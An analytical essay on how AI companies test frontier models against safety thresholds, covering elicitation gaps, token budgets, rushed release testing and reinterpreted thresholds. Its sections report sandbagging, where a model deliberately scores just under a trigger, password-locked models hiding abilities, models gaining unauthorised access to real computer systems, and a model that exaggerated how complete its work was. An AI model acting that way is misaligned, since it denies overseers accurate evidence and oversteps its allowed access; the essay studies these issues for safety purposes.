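The first two gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. Testers usually give models large budgets for software tasks, so the small gains there don't mean that those tasks need little computing time. By contrast, the usual budget for HealthBench is tiny, but a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

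More submissions helped on all five benchmarks, with average gains from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench scores rose by 14 points, even though a larger token budget barely helped. A tester who tries only one method can therefore wrongly conclude that a model has reached its limit.

Hacking tests show stronger effects. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 short hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers longer attacks, including one with 32 steps on a simulated company network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model didn't need special skill to get this improvement.

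AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, illustrates what a larger token budget could mean for a threshold with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. The example spans about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. If a company's trigger were a 20% success rate, the model would reach it at about 14 million tokens. A company that stopped testing at 2 million would measure only a quarter of the trigger score.

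AISI had estimated that time horizons measured with 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the rise from 2 hours to 14 with the larger budget is about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress. That is more than twice the six months Anthropic allowed between full assessments in its 2024 policy. The comparison applies only to hacking, and AISI's test is not Anthropic's, but it shows that a low budget could make a current model look like one from the year before.

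More computing time doesn't always help. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two smaller open models on 60 competition mathematics problems, with reasoning budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. AISI reports that gains are largest when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and small when feedback is weak or absent. It also cites METR results suggesting that performance may not keep improving with longer runs on all software engineering tasks.

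### Is the gap growing?

In hacking tests, the gap between what models can do with a small fixed token budget and with a larger one is growing. AISI found that for models released over the previous year, time horizons rose about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million. If that difference persists, each time the low-budget horizon doubles, the high-budget horizon will roughly triple (2^1.6 ≈ 3) and the ratio between them will grow by about half.

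Older models couldn't make good use of a long run because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular found that this began to change with models released in November 2025, which could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in FrontierMath, where the two oldest models generally stopped improving earlier than the newer ones. A budget that was more than enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's, even if the testers work just as hard.

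Testers can close much of this part of the gap by spending more. In AISI's hacking tests, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000, which a company that spends many millions on training can easily afford. Tests of week-long work would be much more expensive, because each attempt might need billions of tokens.

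Testers sometimes keep a low token budget on purpose. In its May 2026 results, AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. The limit also made models easier to compare. This is a sensible way to track progress, but anyone who takes the resulting horizon as the most a model can do will badly underestimate the model.

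Other causes of the gap may be shrinking. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the testing methods that eight companies disclosed for models released in 2025. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning and several attempts per question in its weapons tests. OpenAI allowed GPT-5 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, and Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. These three companies no longer limited models to one immediate answer, as Meta had in its 2024 test.

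The other five companies, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, didn't mention any elicitation methods for the models in the comparison, though they may have used some. OpenAI also said it applied custom training and prompts where relevant, but didn't specify which tests received them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these reports whether a company's testing effort is keeping up with what its models can do.

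Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers published between 2022 and early 2026 and found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available, and that this lag grew by about 4 points a year on an index of overall ability. Most of the lag comes from researchers testing old or cheap models, so it doesn't measure the gap inside AI companies. Only about a fifth of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, which makes published research a poor way to check a company's results.

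So the gap is growing, at least in hacking, wherever testers keep their budgets fixed. Meanwhile, the more obvious mistakes are becoming less common. If a company raises its budgets as fast as its models get better at using them, its gap doesn't have to grow.

### Fine-tuning as a check

Testers of an ordinary model don't know how much of its ability they have missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried different methods of recovering the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much each method had missed.

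Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well. On tasks that needed long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training a model on one kind of problem could also unlock its ability on others, even when the researchers had hidden that ability behind a different password.

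The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability even without good demonstrations, as long as the researchers could recognise a good answer and had tolerable examples to start from.

Fine-tuning was less effective when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well, and adding more demonstrations didn't solve the problem. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought the models up to the level they reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues add that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or from software that coordinates several copies of it. Testers who fine-tune a model therefore still have to give it good tools and enough time.

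This makes fine-tuning a better check for some thresholds than for others. Testers can find good examples of known hacking techniques and can easily verify whether an exploit works. Good examples are much harder to find for Anthropic's threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons. Few people could write them, and nobody should build a weapon to test a model's plan. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no examples to train on for abilities beyond those of any human.

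The experiments also used fairly small models, and the researchers had installed the locks by fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to remove with more fine-tuning. The results are encouraging for abilities that a model fails to show by accident, but less informative about abilities that a model is trying to hide.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might recognise a test of its hacking ability and do badly on it, which could lead its developers to protect it too weakly. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a company could also make its model hide abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators.

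A model that recognises a test might still do its best, or it might become more cautious and refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. In the second case, some of its low scores would reflect caution rather than a lack of ability. A tester who sees only the scores can't tell caution from inability.

Sandbagging would be harder to cover with a margin than poor tools or small budgets, whose effects a company can usually estimate from earlier models. A model that had learned where the trigger was could deliberately score just under it, however capable it was. The gap would grow with the model's ability, so no fixed margin would be large enough. The password experiments suggest that fine-tuning would expose some hidden abilities, but a company can't rely on this where it has no good demonstrations or can't check the answers.

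### Anthropic's missing techniques

Anthropic's first review of how well it had followed its scaling policy, published in October 2024, found that its testers had omitted some standard techniques from some evaluations. These included chain of thought and best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says these techniques might have elicited "slightly better model performance". Anthropic considered the risk minimal because its tests still showed the models were sufficiently far from the thresholds.

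The testers sounded less confident in its earlier report on Claude 3 Opus. They expected they had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities, and that better prompts, tools and fine-tuning could improve them "quite substantially". They thought their methods were especially far from optimal in the weapons tests. They still didn't believe the model had reached any of the triggers, but acknowledged several ways their tests could have missed it.

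In the new policy, published the same day as the review, Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote that he didn't believe this. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. Stein-Perlman also thought they were unlikely to cross, so the two disagreed about how Anthropic had described its testing rather than about whether those models were dangerous.

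The staff member's argument is reasonable if the models were far below the threshold, because a company can sensibly put less effort into testing such models. Nobody has shown that any of them crossed a threshold.

But Anthropic had measured that distance with the same weak tests. If better prompts could have raised the scores substantially, the models were closer to the thresholds than the scores implied. To show that the models were still far enough away, Anthropic needed separate evidence of how much the scores could rise. For instance, it could have rerun a sample of the tests with chain of thought and best-of-N and applied the largest improvement to the rest. Its announcement doesn't mention such a rerun.

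The missing techniques were also well known and easy to apply. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that chain of thought was worth more than a factor of 9 on many benchmarks, while Anthropic's whole buffer was a factor of 6. The gain on Anthropic's own tests could have been much smaller. But the buffer wasn't meant to cover for leaving out such techniques, so the omission was a small case of erosion rather than proper use of the margin, even though the models were probably safe.

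Anthropic responded to the warning by disclosing the problem and adopting a new policy, which promised at least basic fine-tuning to help models follow instructions and use tools, and to reduce refusals. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year later, it reported using methods that included extended reasoning and multiple attempts.

### How much elicitation is enough?

One approach is for testers to try as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would. Anthropic's 2025 policy took this approach, and the European code of practice asks for something similar. It gives testers a reason to stop, because a model can't add much to the danger from criminals if they can't get it to work. But testers have to guess who the attackers are and how much they will spend. That guess goes out of date as computing gets cheaper and tools improve, so the margin still has to cover future enhancements.

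Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers must do better than attackers, since an attacker needs only one dangerous use that the testers missed. Companies have some advantages, such as helpful-only models and the ability to fine-tune. A company loses these advantages if it releases the model's weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments. If the danger is a model acting on its own, even outdoing every human attacker may not be enough, because the model might use abilities that no tester elicited.

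A company can also accept a known gap, as Anthropic's staff member did in 2024. This saves a lot of work on models that are far from a threshold, but it is much less safe near the threshold, where a small error in the estimated gap could change the decision.

Critics of heavier elicitation can reply that it wastes effort and sets off false alarms. This could happen with the methods McFadyen and colleagues used. They gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, and on Humanity's Last Exam it often took a dozen submissions to get most of the gain. An ordinary user with a dozen different answers might not know which to believe. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

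Whether this overstates the danger depends on the task. A hacker can try a dozen exploits and see which one works, so counting any success is fair. Someone trying to make a weapon can't check a dozen protocols so easily, and may be injured or caught while trying. A weapons test that gives credit for the best of many answers could flag a model that would be little help to a real attacker. The extra safeguards would turn away legitimate users for little benefit.

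Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With very small budgets, this figure is high because the model rarely finishes a task. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. Stopping near the budget with the lowest cost per success avoids a lot of waste, but the model's performance there can be well below its limit. Suppose a $5 run succeeds 25% of the time and a $10 run succeeds 30% of the time. The shorter run costs $20 per success and the longer one about $33. A business would choose the shorter run, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once would pay the extra $13 for a task that the shorter run can't solve.

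Testers can measure a model's performance at several token budgets in one run, because a run of 50 million tokens also records what the model had achieved after 2 million. The same experiment can therefore show what a casual user, a determined criminal and a well-funded group might each get from the model. The company still has to decide which of those scores to compare with its trigger, and if it decides after seeing the results, it can choose the one that lets it release the model.

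## What do release deadlines and fast progress do to the margin?

A release deadline shortens the test, so the margin has to cover a bigger elicitation gap and more measurement error, which are *e* and *m* in the inequality T − A > e + p + m + g. Fast progress raises *g* because it uses up more of the margin between one test and the next, however carefully the testers worked. It also raises *p* if better tools arrive sooner.

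More days of testing help with the first problem but not the second, and they can make the second slightly worse if the company keeps training the model during the tests.

Deadline pressure also tends to make a model look safer than it is. If a tester has no time to repair a broken tool or try a second prompt, the model scores lower, and a low score counts as a pass. When a builder rushes, by contrast, the defects eventually show.

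### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the first big test of the company's new scaling policy. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. A Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal reports that testers squeezed the policy's evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's three anonymous sources said.

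A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

The team had prepared for the short window by holding dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse them. So the deadline shortened the review as well as the tests. The lost review time could matter more than the lost testing days if a score came back unexpectedly high and somebody had to work out why.

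In April the team and senior executives had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because testers can act on a weaker warning when they only have to swap versions than when they have to stop a launch altogether. But its safety depended on how well the team had tested the earlier version.

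GPT-4o also received testing beyond that one week. OpenAI's system card, its published account of the model's risks and testing, describes more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They worked on successive versions from early March to late June. The model launched on 13 May, so their work continued for about six weeks after the launch. Some of that later work may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI had held back at launch.

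The Post's story is good evidence of pressure, since an OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week window. It contains no evidence that the pressure changed a conclusion. Staff expected the model to pass, and the story doesn't describe any dangerous ability that they missed. If GPT-4o was far from every threshold, a week may have been plenty. But staff formed that expectation before the tests, and a company runs the tests in case such expectations are wrong.

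### From months to days

In April 2025 eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the Financial Times that they had "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Many outlets repeated the story, but it counts as one piece of evidence because they all relied on the same reporting. Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which also quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources. When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

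This report is harder to dismiss than the GPT-4o story because it has eight sources rather than three, and some of them worked outside the company. It also describes a change over time rather than a single launch. But the six months for GPT-4 may overstate how long testing normally takes, because the first round of a new kind of test takes longer than later rounds. None of these accounts describes a model that passed after a few days of testing but would have failed after a few months.

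That leaves the effect on safety unknown, so we can't assume the change was harmless. OpenAI could have checked whether less testing was enough by testing one model for a week, continuing for two more months, and publishing what the extra time revealed. If it had revealed almost nothing, the cut would have been a revision based on evidence. Without such a comparison, the cut is better described as erosion.

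Competition helps to explain why companies want to move quickly. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, counts 12 changes of leader among AI companies on one index of model ability since March 2023, so the average lead has lasted between three and four months. A company that tested its best model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could expect a rival to overtake it before the launch.

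### Dates that moved

During its first year of testing models every three months, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late. The company disclosed this in October 2024 and said it had used the three days to improve the tests. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track its compliance.

The arithmetic supports Anthropic's view of the risk. At its estimate of 35-fold annual growth in effective compute, three days of growth come to

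35^(3/365) ≈ 1.03

or about 3%. This is less than 2% of the old sixfold buffer on a logarithmic scale, so the delay was worthwhile if the extra work closed even a tiny elicitation gap. The chain-of-thought prompting that testers had left out of some evaluations can be worth far more than 3%. A compliance rule based on dates catches the harmless failure and can miss the more serious one.

Anthropic had set this deadline to prevent long gaps between tests, while OpenAI's launch date limited how long a test could last. Flexibility about a deadline like Anthropic's lets testers finish their work, but it also lets a busy company put off testing. Anthropic's next policy loosened the deadline considerably, allowing six months between full assessments instead of three.

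Release dates can also move, at least when the danger is easy to explain and already in the news. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August 2026 because it worried that hackers could use it to outmatch human defenders. The delay is weaker evidence that a company would postpone a release over an ambiguous result that only a few testers know about.

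Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It then said it had stopped testing its own AI on cybersecurity problems. That may have been right, since a hacking test that reaches real computers can itself do harm. But models can keep improving while the tests are suspended, so the margin has to cover a longer gap between tests.

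### How much progress fits between two tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.

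At 14 points a year, a company that tests every three months should expect 3.5 points of progress between tests. If it tests every six months, it should expect 7. But a margin that covers only the expected growth will often be too small. Epoch AI also publishes a range around its trend, with an upper end that the next record-setting model should exceed only about one time in twenty. Measured from the trend's value in early June 2026, the figures are:

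| Time between tests | Expected growth | Growth at the upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 3.5 points | about 9 points |
| 6 months | about 7 points | about 13 points |

Some of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the index rather than sudden progress, but a margin has to cover measurement error too.

Progress has been uneven. The record did not move between 17 December 2024 and 31 March 2025. In eleven weeks from early February 2026, it rose by 6.6 points, about twice the trend rate. OpenAI made all the record-setting models in that period, so the rise came from one company's progress rather than from rivals overtaking one another.

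Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, shows how much can arrive in one step. Epoch AI's newsletter two days later gave it a score of 174, compared with a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the trend, five points take

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 joint first with Astra on 23 October. The step was therefore about as large measured from Anthropic's own best model, which is the relevant comparison for Anthropic's margin.

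The size of the step depends on which estimate we use. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, which would make the step 8 points, or about seven months of progress. But Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart gave it 166. Epoch AI's estimates evidently shift over time, so subtracting an old score from a new one can mislead. Five points is the safer figure for the step.

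Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins at 176 on this index and that a company needs six months to build its safeguards. Going by the trend, it sets its trigger 7 points lower, at 169. Its current model scores 168, just below the trigger, and its next model scores 173. The trigger works as designed, but only 3 points remain, which is about two and a half months of progress and less than half the notice the company planned for.

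With a three-month margin, the trigger would be at 172.5. A model at 172 would not trip it, and a five-point step would take the next model to 177. The company would get its first warning when a model was already past the threshold.

A margin's length in months also depends on the rate of progress, which can change. When the best score was rising by 6 points a year, a margin of 3 points gave six months' notice. At 14 points a year, it gives about two and a half months, even if the trigger, the threshold and the testers' effort stay the same. The shrinkage isn't anyone's fault at first, but it becomes erosion if the company learns that progress has sped up and doesn't adjust the margin.

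Companies may not learn quickly that progress has sped up. Epoch AI published its evidence of the acceleration in April 2026, about a year and a half after it began. Anthropic had already doubled its calendar interval between tests from three months to six, one month after the first reasoning models came out. Under the calendar rule alone, the progress allowed between tests rose from about 1.5 points at the old rate to 7 points at the new one, nearly five times as much. Anthropic's separate limit on effective compute could have forced an earlier test.

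The index measures general ability, not danger, so no company could use it alone as a trigger. A model's score also varies by subject. Lee gave Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, a gap that equals about five months of progress on the overall trend. Particular skills can improve much faster than the average. Mantell and Stewart report that leading models had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but six months later won more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty. If a dangerous skill improved that fast, a company that tested every six months could see its models clearly fail the test in one round and clearly pass it in the next.

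The error can also go the other way, because a five-point rise in general ability may add much less than that to what a criminal could do with the model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

### Does testing behave like a padded task?

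If evaluation were like an ordinary padded task, testers with extra time would use it without finding much. AISI found that longer runs uncover more hacking ability, but its experiments varied computing time, not the number of days a team had. The best evidence about days is Anthropic's statement that it improved its tests during the three-day delay, but that is the company's own account of its lapse and includes no before-and-after scores.

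A simple model shows what evidence would help. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a team that keeps looking for it takes τ days on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. The probability of finding it within *d* days is

1 − e^(−d/τ)

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the elicitation gap.) If τ is 2 days, a week of testing finds the ability 97% of the time, and a second week adds very little. If τ is 14 days, a week finds it only 39% of the time and a month finds it 88% of the time. OpenAI's representative, who thought one week was sufficient, and the tester who called the shorter windows reckless may have been assuming different values of τ. A company could estimate τ by recording the day its testers made each important discovery, for several models in a row.

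According to Parkinson's law, testing will expand to fill the time available. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and later spent only days on tests, which is consistent with the law but equally consistent with OpenAI having dropped useful work. The Financial Times's sources said the tests had become less thorough. Even where testing does expand, the extra time isn't necessarily wasted, because trying a fifth prompt may close some of the elicitation gap, whereas polishing a finished part adds little.

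The analogy with schedules fits better when earlier work runs late. The final tests can't start until the model is ready, and the launch follows them. If the launch date doesn't move, any delay in training comes out of the testing time. For a plan with W weeks of training and V weeks of testing, an overrun of a fraction *f* in training leaves

V − fW

weeks for the tests. With ten weeks of training and two of testing, a 10% overrun halves the testing time and a 20% overrun eliminates it. The testing window then works as a schedule buffer for everyone else, whatever the company calls it. Managers on the Columbia programme did something similar when they dropped tests to save days.

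GPT-4o's launch fits this pattern in part. The date was fixed, and the testers planned to have "all systems go the moment we have the model". But the Post doesn't report that the model arrived late, or how long the testers had originally expected to have. OpenAI's leaders may have planned too little time from the start, as in the planning fallacy. If late training was the cause, the launch date should move day for day with the training, but that wouldn't help if the planned testing window was already too short.

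### The case for fewer days

A shorter window doesn't always mean less testing. A company with enough computers can run hundreds of test attempts at the same time and finish in a day what once took weeks. A team that has already built its tools and hired its evaluators can start immediately, as OpenAI's did after its dry runs, and it may know from earlier models which prompts work best. A better measure of effort than the number of days would include staff hours, computing time and the number of methods the testers tried.

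Continuous evaluation could do even more, because it addresses fast progress as well as deadlines. A company can test versions of a model throughout its training. If it tests every two weeks, the expected growth between tests falls from 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index to about half a point. A five-point step such as Claude Fable 5.2's would then probably show up as a series of smaller ones, and the alarm could go off while the company still had time to prepare. In the final week before launch, the company would only have to check what had changed since the last version.

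OpenAI's outside red teamers worked roughly this way on GPT-4o. They had been using early versions for about two months when the model launched. But the last stages of training can change a model a lot, so results from an earlier version may not hold for the final one.

Some tests also can't be rushed. To find out whether a model lets novices carry out a laboratory procedure that they couldn't manage without it, a company has to give them time to do the work. Such trials are especially relevant to biological weapons, but a tight deadline makes it tempting to replace them with questions that a computer can mark overnight. The questions may be good enough if the model fails nearly all of them. If the model is close to the threshold, the company needs the slower trial and has to start it early enough for a bad result to delay the launch.

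## What happens to a threshold when a model comes close to it?

When a model scores near a threshold, its developer can start applying the precautions or decide that the score means less than the policy implied. The second choice is sometimes right, because developers often discover that a test was too easy or a threshold badly worded only when a model gets close. Few people look hard at a threshold that seems years away. But precautions are also most likely to delay a product when a model is close to the threshold.

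A developer can reinterpret a result by replacing the test, relabelling the trigger, relying on judgement once the tests no longer work, or comparing the model with rival models instead of a fixed standard. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, but it publishes long accounts of its decisions, so these cases don't show that it reinterprets results more often than other companies do.

### Replacing a test that seems too cautious

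Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could replace a test that had triggered too early, but only after finding that the test left more than the intended sixfold buffer. Conversely, if it discovered that a model already on sale could pass the tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Google has a looser procedure for updating its alert thresholds. It consults outside experts only "as needed", and it requires the new buffer to be "appropriate" without specifying a size.

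This could become a problem if Google updated the threshold repeatedly. Suppose danger begins at 80 and the alert threshold is 60. A model reaches 60, experts judge it to be safe, and Google raises the alert threshold by two-fifths of the remaining margin, to 68. If the same thing happens with the next two models, the threshold rises to 72.8 and then 75.7, and the margin shrinks from 20 points to about 4. Each step could look reasonable, because each model was below 80. Anthropic's old rule offered more protection against this, since replacement tests were supposed to keep the same sixfold buffer.

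In September 2026, Anthropic set aside a test result that fell in the range it associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself. The result came from a version without safety training. Anthropic classed it as "inconclusive" because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

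Both reasons are sensible, since a simulated person may be much easier to persuade than a real one. But a high score on an easy test still tells the company something. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

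If it fails, the chance falls to about 1.4%. A pass is far from proof that the model is dangerous, but a model that passes is about eleven times as likely to be dangerous as one that fails. Once its model passes, a company that relied on low scores has lost its best evidence of safety and needs a harder test. For the dangers covered by its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so an inconclusive result counted against the model.

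### Relabelling the line

In 2024 Anthropic began to describe its limits as red and yellow lines. A red line was a capability threshold, meaning an ability too dangerous for the company's present safeguards. A yellow line was an easier test that sat below the red line and served as the trigger.

An outside critic noticed that Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus called passing half of the five autonomy tasks a "yellow line". The 2023 policy seemed to say that a model with that score had already reached level 3. If so, Anthropic had turned a binding limit into a warning without amending its policy. The critic accepted that Claude 3 Opus had not reached the line, so the company had not broken a promise. But the critic argued that if the limit was too low, Anthropic should raise it officially.

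An Anthropic employee replied that "yellow line" was just the company's name for the policy's threshold expressed as a test score. Anthropic had also replaced the five placeholder tasks with what it considered a better test of the same ability. It later conceded that the policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a formal update for this change.

Another participant in the dispute suggested a reading under which Anthropic had kept to its policy but built a poor alarm. On this reading, a model reached the red line if it could pass more than half of all tasks of this kind, and the five tasks were a small sample. Suppose a model can pass exactly half of all such tasks. Its results on five of them are then like five coin tosses, and the chance that it passes two or fewer, and so misses the trigger, is

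(1 + 5 + 10) / 32 = 50%

A model that can pass 60% of such tasks would still miss the trigger about 32% of the time. Anthropic gave models ten tries at each task, which would make the trigger more sensitive, but only if the red line required a model to succeed more reliably than one time in ten. The policy did not make clear whether it did.

The critic withdrew the accusation in October 2024 after concluding that the policy was ambiguous and had not really made the commitment. The dispute is weak evidence that Anthropic evaded a limit and better evidence that careful readers could not tell where the limit was. That ambiguity would have made the limit easy to reinterpret under pressure.

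Anthropic's teams had informally estimated a 30% chance that three more months of work on elicitation would take the model over the autonomy line. They estimated the same chance for at least one of the weapons lines and a 5% chance for the hacking line. A staff member who had contributed to the estimates cautioned that they were very uncertain, but thought it reasonable to continue regardless of the numbers because the yellow lines already contained a buffer. The staff member thought the company should ideally keep updating its yellow-line tests to stay ahead of its models until the safeguards were ready. That is safe only if the company knows where the red line is, because otherwise it can't tell how far it can move the yellow line.

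Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when it assessed a model called Claude Mythos Preview against its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that under "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help. But it had meant the threshold to require a major change in what attackers could do, comparable to giving them constant access to a world-leading expert, and it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold in that sense. Anthropic rewrote the threshold the following month.

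Anthropic has a good case. If many ordinary models meet a definition of extreme danger, the definition is probably wrong. Anthropic also told readers about the problem when it could have kept quiet. But it decided what the words meant after it knew how the model had performed, and it chose the meaning that let the model pass.

### When the tests become too easy

Mythos Preview also saturated many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so the company had to use evidence it considered weaker to decide whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. It looked at whether its models were improving faster than before, a measure it called noisy and backward-looking, and asked staff who used the model about its strengths and weaknesses.

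The model's gains were above the previous trend. Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI doing its research, and concluded "with less confidence than for any prior model" that the model fell short of the threshold, which required the ability to compress two years of progress into one. It also disclosed finding oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do.

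By September, models released after Mythos Preview had improved at roughly the old rate from a higher starting point, so Anthropic now described Mythos Preview's jump as a one-time event. On the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1, released about three months later, scored 162.0. But the 95% range for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, which is so wide that the index could easily fail to show a real change of pace over a few months.

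Anthropic had by then stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Its most important evidence was now its staff's experience of using the model, Mythos 5.1. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored key instructions. They did not think it was close to replacing them, and especially not the more senior researchers.

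The company had also built a harder test, CoBench, from its own records. A model sees the code, logs and messages as they stood at some past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. This is a sound response to saturation, because outsiders can check later models against a figure that Anthropic published before any of them reached it. But the test is limited, because a model could greatly speed up research without being able to replace everyone who does it.

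METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, and ran only a few tests itself.

Anthropic warned that its measures of research speed lag behind events, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration. As Zinner reported, it declared the threshold met ten weeks after publishing the September assessment, because of what it expected from future models. So a company can reach a judgement that is inconvenient for it. But ten weeks is very little warning, and a company that needed six months to prepare would have had to start while it still officially held that the threshold had not been met.

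Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic considered anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that included images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic therefore treats the model as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic gave more weight to what experts found when they worked with the model. The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights such as a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic concluded that weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement kept the model below the threshold. It was modestly less confident in this conclusion because these weaknesses may have been worse in the version the experts used than in the one it released.

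A planning exercise gave less reassuring results. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease experts scored slightly better than the three without, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best of those three beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure. The higher threshold concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, and here it seems to have largely done so. However, five teams and one task are too few to be conclusive, and the exercise tested designing a defence, which is different from making a weapon.

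### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what was wrong with this evidence.

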